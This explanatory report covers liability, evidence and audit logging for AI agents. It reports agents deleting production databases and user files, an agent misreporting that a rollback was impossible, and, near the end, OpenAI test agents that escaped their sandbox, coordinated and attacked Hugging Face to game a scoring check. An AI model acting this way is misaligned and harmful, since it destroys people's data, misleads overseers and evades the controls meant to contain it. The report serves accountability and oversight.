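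The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also leave out what caused that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

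Models may have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So an agent's explanation could sometimes be accurate because it draws on the agent's internal states, but a reader can't tell when. None of these experiments involved an agent explaining a deleted database, and all used models that are now old.

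The confessions also contain questionable details. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which seems inconsistent with a 12-day experiment. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule that forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is at least as dangerous, but it is not a git command, so the quoted rule did not strictly cover it. The agent may still have violated the intent of that rule, or another rule in PocketOS's instructions.

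That difference matters for liability. If a clear instruction prohibited the deletion, the agent failed to follow it, and attention turns to the model and Cursor's controls. If the instructions covered only git, whoever wrote them left out a serious danger. Reading the full instructions would help settle this, unlike asking the agent again.

Crane's post does not quote any reasoning that the agent wrote before it sent the command. Such reasoning would be better evidence than the apology, though still imperfect, and a log recorded at the time would be better than either. The apology is most useful as a list of claims to check. Lemkin likewise learned from the rollback that checking the documentation was more useful than the agent's assurance.

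### Who could have stopped the deletion

Four parties controlled part of what happened at PocketOS, and each could have taken a step that did not require knowing why the agent acted.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | How readily the model takes drastic steps | Train and test the model to ask before deleting anything the user had not mentioned |
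| Cursor, the integrator | Standing instructions and approval steps | Hold any command that deletes data in an outside service until a person approves it |
| Railway, the host | The powers of tokens and the effect of a delete command | Delay deletions through the API, as it already did on its website |
| PocketOS, the deployer and user | The token, the files within the agent's reach, its own backups | Keep the token off that computer, and keep a recent copy of the data with another company |

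Anthropic's influence was the least certain. Better training makes a reckless deletion less likely, but nobody can train a model to know that a particular volume keeps a business running. Anthropic also didn't know that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file.

Cursor was more directly involved. According to its documentation, as quoted by Crane, "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. The agent sent its command from the command line, where such a guardrail should have had a chance to catch it. Neither account explains why it did not. Crane also does not say whether PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, which lets the agent run commands without asking. If it had, PocketOS shares responsibility for the command running without approval.

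PocketOS created the token and stored it where the agent could find it. Crane says he intended the token only for managing domains and would never have stored it had he known what it could do. But his intention did not limit the token's powers. By giving the agent access to the computer's files, PocketOS had in effect given it access to everything those files could unlock, including the live database. Permissions are an important source of responsibility because whoever grants them decides how much damage an agent's wrong conclusion can do, even if nobody can predict that conclusion.

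PocketOS had little help in seeing the danger, though. A small company that creates a token for domain names has no particular reason to suspect that the token can also erase a database. But PocketOS could see for itself that its newest independent backup was three months old. Not having a newer one was a serious omission for a business whose clients depended on the data every day.

Railway had the simplest remedy, which was to let customers undo deletions made through its API. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API took effect immediately. Railway had also been warned. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost production data, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on the company's support forum. An employee replied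 that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and quoted documentation that said so.

That customer appears to have made the mistake personally, without an AI agent. A single wrong command could therefore cause a permanent loss, whoever sent it. The exchange also seems inconsistent with Railway's later explanation that it keeps offsite disaster backups for everyone. PocketOS got its data back after a post attracted wide attention, but the forum thread contains no record of the other customer recovering theirs. Abdelwahab does not mention that case.

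Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it would also wait 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the change and linked it to the agent's use of a token with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too and will reconsider how its website explains tokens. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

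A delay works however confident the agent is, but the service may still stop when its volume disappears, and someone must notice the mistake within two days. Maria Keller's daughter discovered her closed account the next morning, but many wrong changes to a database stay hidden for much longer. Delaying deletion also doesn't stop an agent from overwriting good records with bad ones.

Agents kept deleting people's work. In October 2026 an agent deleted a television edit. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages, and that the files survived only because Dropbox kept earlier versions Claude could not reach. Cross also describes a September case that more closely resembles PocketOS's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had instructions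 to change only a test copy, but it misread where that copy ended and deleted about 48,000 real files.

### What the contracts promise

Between businesses, the contract usually decides who pays for a loss, even if the other party could have prevented it. The suppliers write these contracts. The important terms are warranties, which are promises about the quality of a service; exclusions, which rule out compensation for certain losses; and caps, which limit total compensation.

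These companies' published standard terms all offer the service "as is", meaning with almost no warranty. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that buy access to its models directly. Cursor's *Terms of Service* apply to its users unless their employer has a separate agreement. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from January. PocketOS may have been on different terms, but Railway's *Terms of Service* for ordinary customers also disclaim warranties and cap damages.

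| Company | Responsibility placed on the customer | Losses excluded | Cap on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deciding whether output is suitable and when a person should review it | Lost data, profits and business, among others | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Cursor | All risks of using its suggestions | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Fees paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more |
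| Railway | All use of the access it provides, and making backups | Lost data, the cost of recovering it, lost revenue | Amounts paid in the previous 12 months |

Under Cursor's terms, a customer who turns on automatic execution, which lets agents act without approval, accepts "all risks", expressly including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for safeguards and monitoring. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates the broader clause, which makes users bear the risks of Cursor's suggestions, to June 2025. A customer could argue that the company's advertising promised guardrails, but in the sentence Crane quotes, the company says only that they "can stop" destructive commands. Business customers with a separate contract would need to check that contract, and Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* accepts no liability for features still in beta testing.

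Replit's terms go further. A September 2026 version excluded both direct and indirect damages, as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages*. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, counts similar clauses at 281 of the 343 platforms it follows. That number is rough because some of its examples have little to do with damages, but clauses limiting a supplier's liability are certainly common.

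Replit also publishes a table dividing responsibilities between itself and its customers. Replit is responsible for generating code, for the software around the agent and for backing up the databases it manages. Customers are responsible for checking that the code is correct and for approving sensitive actions that the agent proposes. Replit advises them to review each action carefully instead of clicking through the approval. This division is reasonable if the agent proposes the action and waits for an answer. Lemkin's agent deleted the database without asking, so he had no chance to approve or reject the deletion.

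The exclusions and the cap in Railway's agreement do not apply to damages from fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Under California law, which governs the agreement, gross negligence means a failure to take even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. A customer could point to the forum thread of 13 April as proof that Railway knew what one mistaken command could do, and to the website's 48-hour delay as proof that a remedy existed. Railway could reply that its documentation warned that the deletion was permanent, and that customers' own programs relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. That reply would probably defeat a claim of gross negligence, but it might not defeat one of ordinary carelessness.

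Courts do not enforce every exclusion. In England, a business can often challenge an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms. But Cursor's terms are governed by Texas law and Railway's by California law, so a small company would have to pay American lawyers to find out how much of the contract is enforceable.

### What PocketOS and its clients could recover

Suppose a company in PocketOS's position never gets its data back. It pays Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month. It spends $20,000 rebuilding records and owes its clients $60,000 for the disruption, so its loss is $80,000.

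Cursor's cap would be six months' fees, or $1,200. Railway's would be 12 months' fees, or $6,000. Even if the company proved both suppliers at fault and received the maximum from each, it would recover $7,200, or 9% of its loss. It might well receive less, because Railway's agreement excludes the cost of recovering data regardless of the cap, and Cursor would owe nothing if the company had accepted the risks of automatic execution.

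Recovering losses from Anthropic would be even harder. A Cursor customer contracts with Cursor, so Anthropic's commercial terms would normally apply only between Anthropic and Cursor. Even if the company had bought access to Claude directly, the terms would exclude liability for lost data and lost business. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' lawsuits only when they allege that its service or output infringes intellectual property, which does not cover an agent's mistaken deletion.

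The car rental companies have no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway. They could sue all three for negligence, but negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss such as a morning's missed bookings. Their natural claim is against PocketOS, under whatever terms it gave them. If those terms resemble its suppliers' terms, each rental company might recover a few months' subscription fees. A traveller who arrived to find no car would in turn have a claim against the rental company, even though it had done nothing wrong and did not know about the agent. The EU's new product liability rules do not compensate for data used only for business, so they will not help the rental companies recover more.

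PocketOS could even have to pay for a lawsuit against one of its suppliers. Under Railway's enterprise agreement, a customer must indemnify Railway, meaning cover its losses, when the customer's negligence leads to an outsider's claim. If a rental company sued Railway and a court found that PocketOS had carelessly left the token in a file, Railway could require PocketOS to cover its losses, and the cap would not apply. Railway's promise to indemnify customers covers only intellectual property.

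The agreement defines a customer's authorised users as its "employees, consultants, contractors, and agents", evidently with people in mind. An AI agent is probably not an agent in that sense, since it is not a legal person. But the customer is also responsible for all uses that result from the access Railway gives it, and that wording seems broad enough to cover a command from software that found a valid token.

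These clauses had little to do with what PocketOS and Lemkin received. Railway recovered the data even though its standard enterprise terms make customers responsible for backups. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but the recovery left him with a much smaller loss to claim. Masad offered Lemkin a refund within days of his first complaint. Railway and Replit had reputations to protect, and both customers had large audiences or found one. A customer whose complaint went unnoticed would have to rely on the contract.

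### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Insurance can cover a loss that the contract leaves with the customer, but ordinary policies were not written with agents in mind. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and physical damage, so it is a poor fit for a deleted database. It is also becoming less useful for losses involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers that adopt the broadest exclusion need not pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI.

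Two other kinds of policy are more likely to help PocketOS. Cyber insurance can pay for restoring data and for income lost during an outage. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, can pay claims from clients who received faulty service. Whether either covers an agent's mistake depends on the wording. A cyber policy that pays only when an intruder breaks in may not pay when the company's own tool deletes the data with a valid token. One that also covers accidental deletion or system failure probably would, unless it has an AI exclusion. An "absolute" exclusion that the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted for several types of policy, including errors and omissions, applies to almost any use of AI.

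Specialist insurance for losses from AI errors has begun to appear. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that the policy would pay out when a system performed worse than expected. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify.

That suits a chatbot that gets worse over time better than it suits PocketOS, because an agent can delete a database while performing as well as it always has. If an agent completes 95% of its tasks correctly in tests, a failure in the remaining 5% is part of its expected performance, even if it destroys the company's records. A business buying cover for an agent should therefore ask whether the policy pays for a single costly mistake, whether it covers clients' losses as well as the business's own, and whether the insurer could refuse a claim because the agent had access to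 a powerful token.

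## The Cruise robotaxi collision: what an audit log can prove

Before an insurer pays a claim or a court decides who was careless, somebody has to establish what the AI system did. An agent's admission of error is poor evidence of that. Much better evidence is an audit log, which records, as events happen, what the system was told, what it was permitted to do and what it did. One of the most detailed public examples comes from a driverless car that ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

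The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with its regulators. In an annex, the engineering consultancy Exponent explained why the car behaved as it did.

### What the car recorded

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing Fifth Street against a red signal when a Nissan hit her without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent measured its timeline in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

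| Seconds | What the data show |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
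| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops, for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

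Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The two collisions were only 2.9 seconds apart. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and then need more than a second to brake from that speed.

The car dragged the woman after its software misclassified the collision. The software estimated the point of impact from tracking data recorded the instant before, when the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop, so the car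 drove on.

This was a confident error. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because a separate monitor, which did not need to identify a person, detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

The data also ruled out a failure to recognise a pedestrian as the cause of the dragging. The software had repeatedly lost track of the woman as a pedestrian in the last second before the collision, but Exponent found that Cruise's collision system responded in the same way to a pedestrian and to any other small object. Better recognition alone would not have changed what the car did after the impact. Exponent also found no hardware fault that could have contributed.

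Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied, spoke to Cruise's engineers and viewed the recordings in a program Cruise had built, and it said it could not guarantee that the material was complete. Cruise also blacked out much of the published annex as confidential business information. Still, the main finding was unfavourable to Cruise, which had paid for the work, and the camera footage independently shows the car moving off again. Cruise said Exponent's findings matched its own analysis, and that it had updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

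### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of the lawyers and government-affairs staff who were about to brief officials. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Nobody planned to describe the dragging aloud unless an official asked.

At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, the presenter had trouble with his internet connection. He also paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Either he or an official remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move a car with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had done so.

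Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed a written report at 2:37 p.m. The report left out the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it later said he had not known about the dragging. Colleagues who edited his draft changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her.

A second report was due ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning only her medical condition, but the paralegal took this to mean there was no news at all. Cruise told NHTSA that there were no updates. (Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October.) Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

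California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a separate meeting on 3 October and maintains that Cruise's video ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said the presenter had played the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not determine which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played the full one and that a poor connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end.

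Investigators could account for the car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but another gap in the records kept them from determining who had seen the photographs from the scene. Some of these photographs showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not which photographs they had looked at. An agent's log has the same weakness if it records that the agent opened a customer database but not which records it read.

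### The cost of incomplete disclosure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Three financial penalties followed.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of the first two written reports |
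| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | Submitting a false record to a federal investigation |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission ruled that Cruise had to explain why it should not pay a higher amount, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay that amount.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* acknowledges that the agency received the full video before the first written report. The agency still demanded $1.5 million and two years of regular reports on Cruise's operations and safety. Giving NHTSA the video did not excuse Cruise from explaining in writing what had happened. Presumably, a company that gave a regulator 10,000 lines of an agent's log without an explanation would not be excused either.

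The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel relied heavily on the attempts to play the full video, whereas the charge concerned the written report.

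Three facts about Quinn Emanuel's report on the collision suggest caution about an investigation that a company commissions into itself. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview the officials who said that Cruise had misled them.

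The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian was much larger, at more than $8 million, according to Fortune. Losing its permit probably cost Cruise more than either. The company halted driving across the United States, and its chief executive and other senior staff left.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and said it would combine Cruise's technical team with its own, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the collision may not have been the decisive reason. GM later cut nearly half of Cruise's workforce, CBT News reported. It still plans to develop self-driving cars for private owners that could later carry paying passengers, according to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double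 as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing crash data

Cruise gave a regulator its video within a day, whereas the plaintiffs in a case against Tesla spent years trying to get the equivalent data.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

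The Washington Post and the electric-car site Electrek reported on the data dispute in August 2025. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor readings, then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. A hacker known as greentheonly, working for the victims' side, recovered data from the car's computer, including traces of the upload, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. Tesla called this an honest mistake, while the victims' lawyers called it concealment. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings were defective, so its verdict does not settle which side was right about the file.

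The data became central at trial because it let experts reconstruct what the car's software had detected before the crash. Vehicle data also helped Tesla by showing that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. If the court measured that limit against Tesla's $43 million, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the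 total to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in July.

In both cases the company with most to lose from the data also controlled it. The victims in Florida at least had a wrecked car for an expert to open. An agent that runs on a supplier's servers leaves nothing comparable, so a customer who wants evidence has to arrange for it beforehand. (In the EU, a court will be able to presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose.)

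### What an agent's log needs

Running the agent again does not replace a log. A repeat run can turn out differently, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model and the bank's records may have changed.

Suppose the bank whose agent merged the accounts of Maria Keller and her daughter had kept a proper log. The relevant part might have looked like this:

| No. | Time | Entry | Question it settles |
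|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:00 | Task from the operations team: "Clear out duplicate accounts"; standing instructions, version 14 | What did people tell the agent to do? |
| 2 | 02:00:00 | Exact model version and settings | Which system did the work? |
| 3 | 02:00:01 | Permissions: read customer records, close accounts, move balances; head of operations granted them on 3 March | What could the agent do, and who allowed it? |
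| 4 | 02:14:07 | Retrieved two customer records, with names and addresses but no dates of birth | What information did the agent have? |
| 5 | 02:14:09 | Model's written reasoning: "Same name and address, so this is a duplicate" | What explanation did the model generate? |
| 6 | 02:14:10 | Approval: none; the bank's rules did not require one | Did a person agree to the closure? |
| 7 | 02:14:11 | Tool call: close the newer account and move its balance to the older one | What did the agent try to do? |
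| 8 | 02:14:12 | Result from the bank's system: account closed, balance moved | What actually happened? |
| 9 | 02:15:30 | Agent's report: "Removed one duplicate. No issues found." | What did the agent tell the bank? |

Entry 4 would matter most in a dispute between the bank and its suppliers. If the agent had retrieved two different dates of birth and ignored them, the bank could complain about the model. But the agent never had the dates, so attention turns to the integrator, who decided what the product would look up, and to the bank, which deployed it. The log has to keep a copy of the information as it was at the time, because closing the account altered the records.

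Entry 6 shows that no clerk approved the closure, so no clerk can fairly be blamed for it. If one had, the entry should also contain what was on the clerk's screen.

Entries 7 and 8 are separate because an agent can request an action that never happens. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion of his database, and a log of only the agent's statements would have recorded that mistake as fact. Failed and blocked requests belong in the log too, because a pattern such as ten refused attempts to close accounts would be a useful warning.

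The log should clearly label entry 5 as model output. The entry proves that the model wrote those words at 02:14:09, before anyone had complained, but not that the shared address caused the closure. If the log put entry 5 under a heading such as "reason for closure", a judge might take the model's text as proof of the cause.

The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. DeBardeleben illustrates the risk with an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that had exposed the problem, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists needed. It might do this without any wish to deceive them, simply because the task was easier to finish without the diagnostic.

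### Detecting changes to the log

A bank facing a lawsuit might be tempted to add a date-of-birth check to entry 4. Hash chaining makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in a good one, a change to a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, the program calculates the fingerprint of each entry from its contents together with the previous fingerprint:

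$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint and $H$ is the hash function.

In a simplified version, each entry is a number, and each fingerprint is the last two digits of seven times the previous fingerprint plus the new entry, starting from zero. The entries 12, 30 and 45 then have the fingerprints 12, 14 and 43. If somebody changes the second entry from 30 to 31, the fingerprints become 12, 15 and 50. Anyone who had noted the original final fingerprint, 43, would know that the log had changed. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has so many possible fingerprints that nobody could find a matching forgery by trial and error.

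The chain alone does not stop the bank from cheating. If the bank holds the only copy, it can change entry 4, recalculate every later fingerprint and present a consistent log. Somebody outside the bank, such as an auditor, a regulator or a service that publishes fingerprints, therefore has to hold a fingerprint that the bank cannot alter.

How often the bank sends fingerprints to the auditor also matters. The agent closed the account at 02:14, and the daughter called later that morning. If the bank sent a fingerprint only at midnight, it would have most of a day after her call to rewrite the entries. If it sent one every hour, the auditor would have a fingerprint covering the closure by 03:00, before anyone knew of a reason to rewrite them.

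An auditor who holds only fingerprints can prove that a log has changed but cannot restore a lost one. In the Tesla case, a fingerprint would have shown that the crash file existed, and whether a file that turned up later was the original. To give the victims' experts the video, an independent custodian would have needed a full copy, which costs more and exposes more private data. A sensible compromise is to deposit fingerprints for everything, and full copies for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

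None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the bank's software wrongly recorded that a clerk had approved the closure, the chain would preserve the false approval.

### What a log leaves unexplained

Exponent could trace the dragging to a wrong conclusion because Cruise's engineers had built a component to determine where an impact had occurred. That component produced a separate output, "side collision," which investigators could compare with the camera footage. A language model has no equivalent component for deciding whether two customers are the same person. The bank's log shows the information the model received, the text it generated, and the action that followed.

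An integrator can narrow that gap by taking the important decision out of the model. If a separate program compares the dates of birth, the log can record the result of a known calculation. Investigators can also run the same model many times with and without the missing dates, which would show how the model tends to behave but not what caused this particular closure.

Long logs are also hard to interpret. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive mistake in failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems, after people had marked the agent and step responsible. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 agent logs that people had annotated, and the best one scored 11% at finding and classifying the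 errors. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but these results are still a reason to have a person confirm an automated diagnosis before anyone uses it to assign blame.

Some evidence never reaches a log. On the night of the collision, Cruise employees gathered on a video call known as the war room. Two of them later remembered a discussion there about the car dragging the woman, but they could not say who had taken part. An agent's log is similarly incomplete if a manager changes the instructions by phone, or if the agent passes part of the job to another company's agent that keeps its own records or none. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that something did not happen, unless the software had to create an entry in order to act.

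Logs also collect private information. The Keller log contains names, addresses and account details, and a year of the agent's work would contain those of thousands of customers who never had a problem. Protecting privacy can also delay an investigation. A contractor who photographed the Cruise scene was told to bring in his phone instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman.

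Deleting private data can also break a hash chain, because the remaining fingerprints no longer match. The usual solution is to store the data separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the bank can delete the data and leave the chain intact. But a fingerprint can still reveal a date of birth, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates and anyone could fingerprint them all to see which one matched. Adding a secret random value to each date before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

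### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging in AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are systems for uses the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products. The Act's duties fall mainly on the deployer and the "provider", which puts the system on the market and is often the integrator.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
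|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Build it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least as long |

Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

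So a provider could comply with Article 12 without recording everything in the Keller log. The article does not mention hash chains or outside custody, and does not require the model's written reasoning. Other parts of the Act add some protection. For example, after a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

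Six months is a short minimum. A nonexistent case in an English prosecutor's record went unnoticed for almost that long, and the Florida jury heard about the Tesla data more than six years after the crash. The Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so a company whose mistakes tend to surface late should keep logs for longer. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A company can comply with both by deleting routine entries on schedule and preserving the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains.

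The phrase "under its control" could also leave a gap. If a bank uses an agent that runs on the integrator's servers, the integrator may hold the detailed log while the bank has only the agent's reports. The bank's contract should give it access to the log, and a copy if the integrator closes down.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

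Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. The list of high-risk uses does not include removing duplicate bank accounts or the routine coding that PocketOS's agent was doing. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 12 would not apply directly to a robotaxi like Cruise's. For these systems, a company will keep logs only if another law or a contract requires it, or if it chooses to as a precaution.

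Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including one on logging. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's main arguments for postponing the duties. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose will be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

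Software engineers have also begun to agree on log formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has drafted common names for recording which model an agent used, which tools it called and how long each step took. It recommends leaving out the text of instructions and answers by default, because it may be sensitive and very long. A company that accepts the default will know, for example, that its agent looked up two customers and closed an account, but it may have no copy of what the agent read about them.

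## The Hugging Face break-in: outside investigators and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test by improper means, and many of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds, so this was not simply a confident error like the Cruise car's misjudged collision or the Kellers' merged accounts. The case is a useful contrast because outsiders examined the agents' records within weeks and California sued OpenAI within four months.

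It is also unusually clear that OpenAI has to answer for the damage. It trained the models, built them into agents, put them to work and set their tasks, four roles that had been divided among Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS. Flaws in other companies' software helped the agents, but OpenAI ran them itself, without an integrator or customer.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' actual abilities. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

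Each agent was told to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited that way, an unintended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about the scoring.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed that the scoring program would also check the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get around this check. As far as the outside investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place.

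A mistaken conclusion helped cause even this incident. The attack still wasn't an honest mistake, because the agents disregarded a rule they had on record, as Alice's assistant does in IMDA's hypothetical.

### What METR examined

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

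OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

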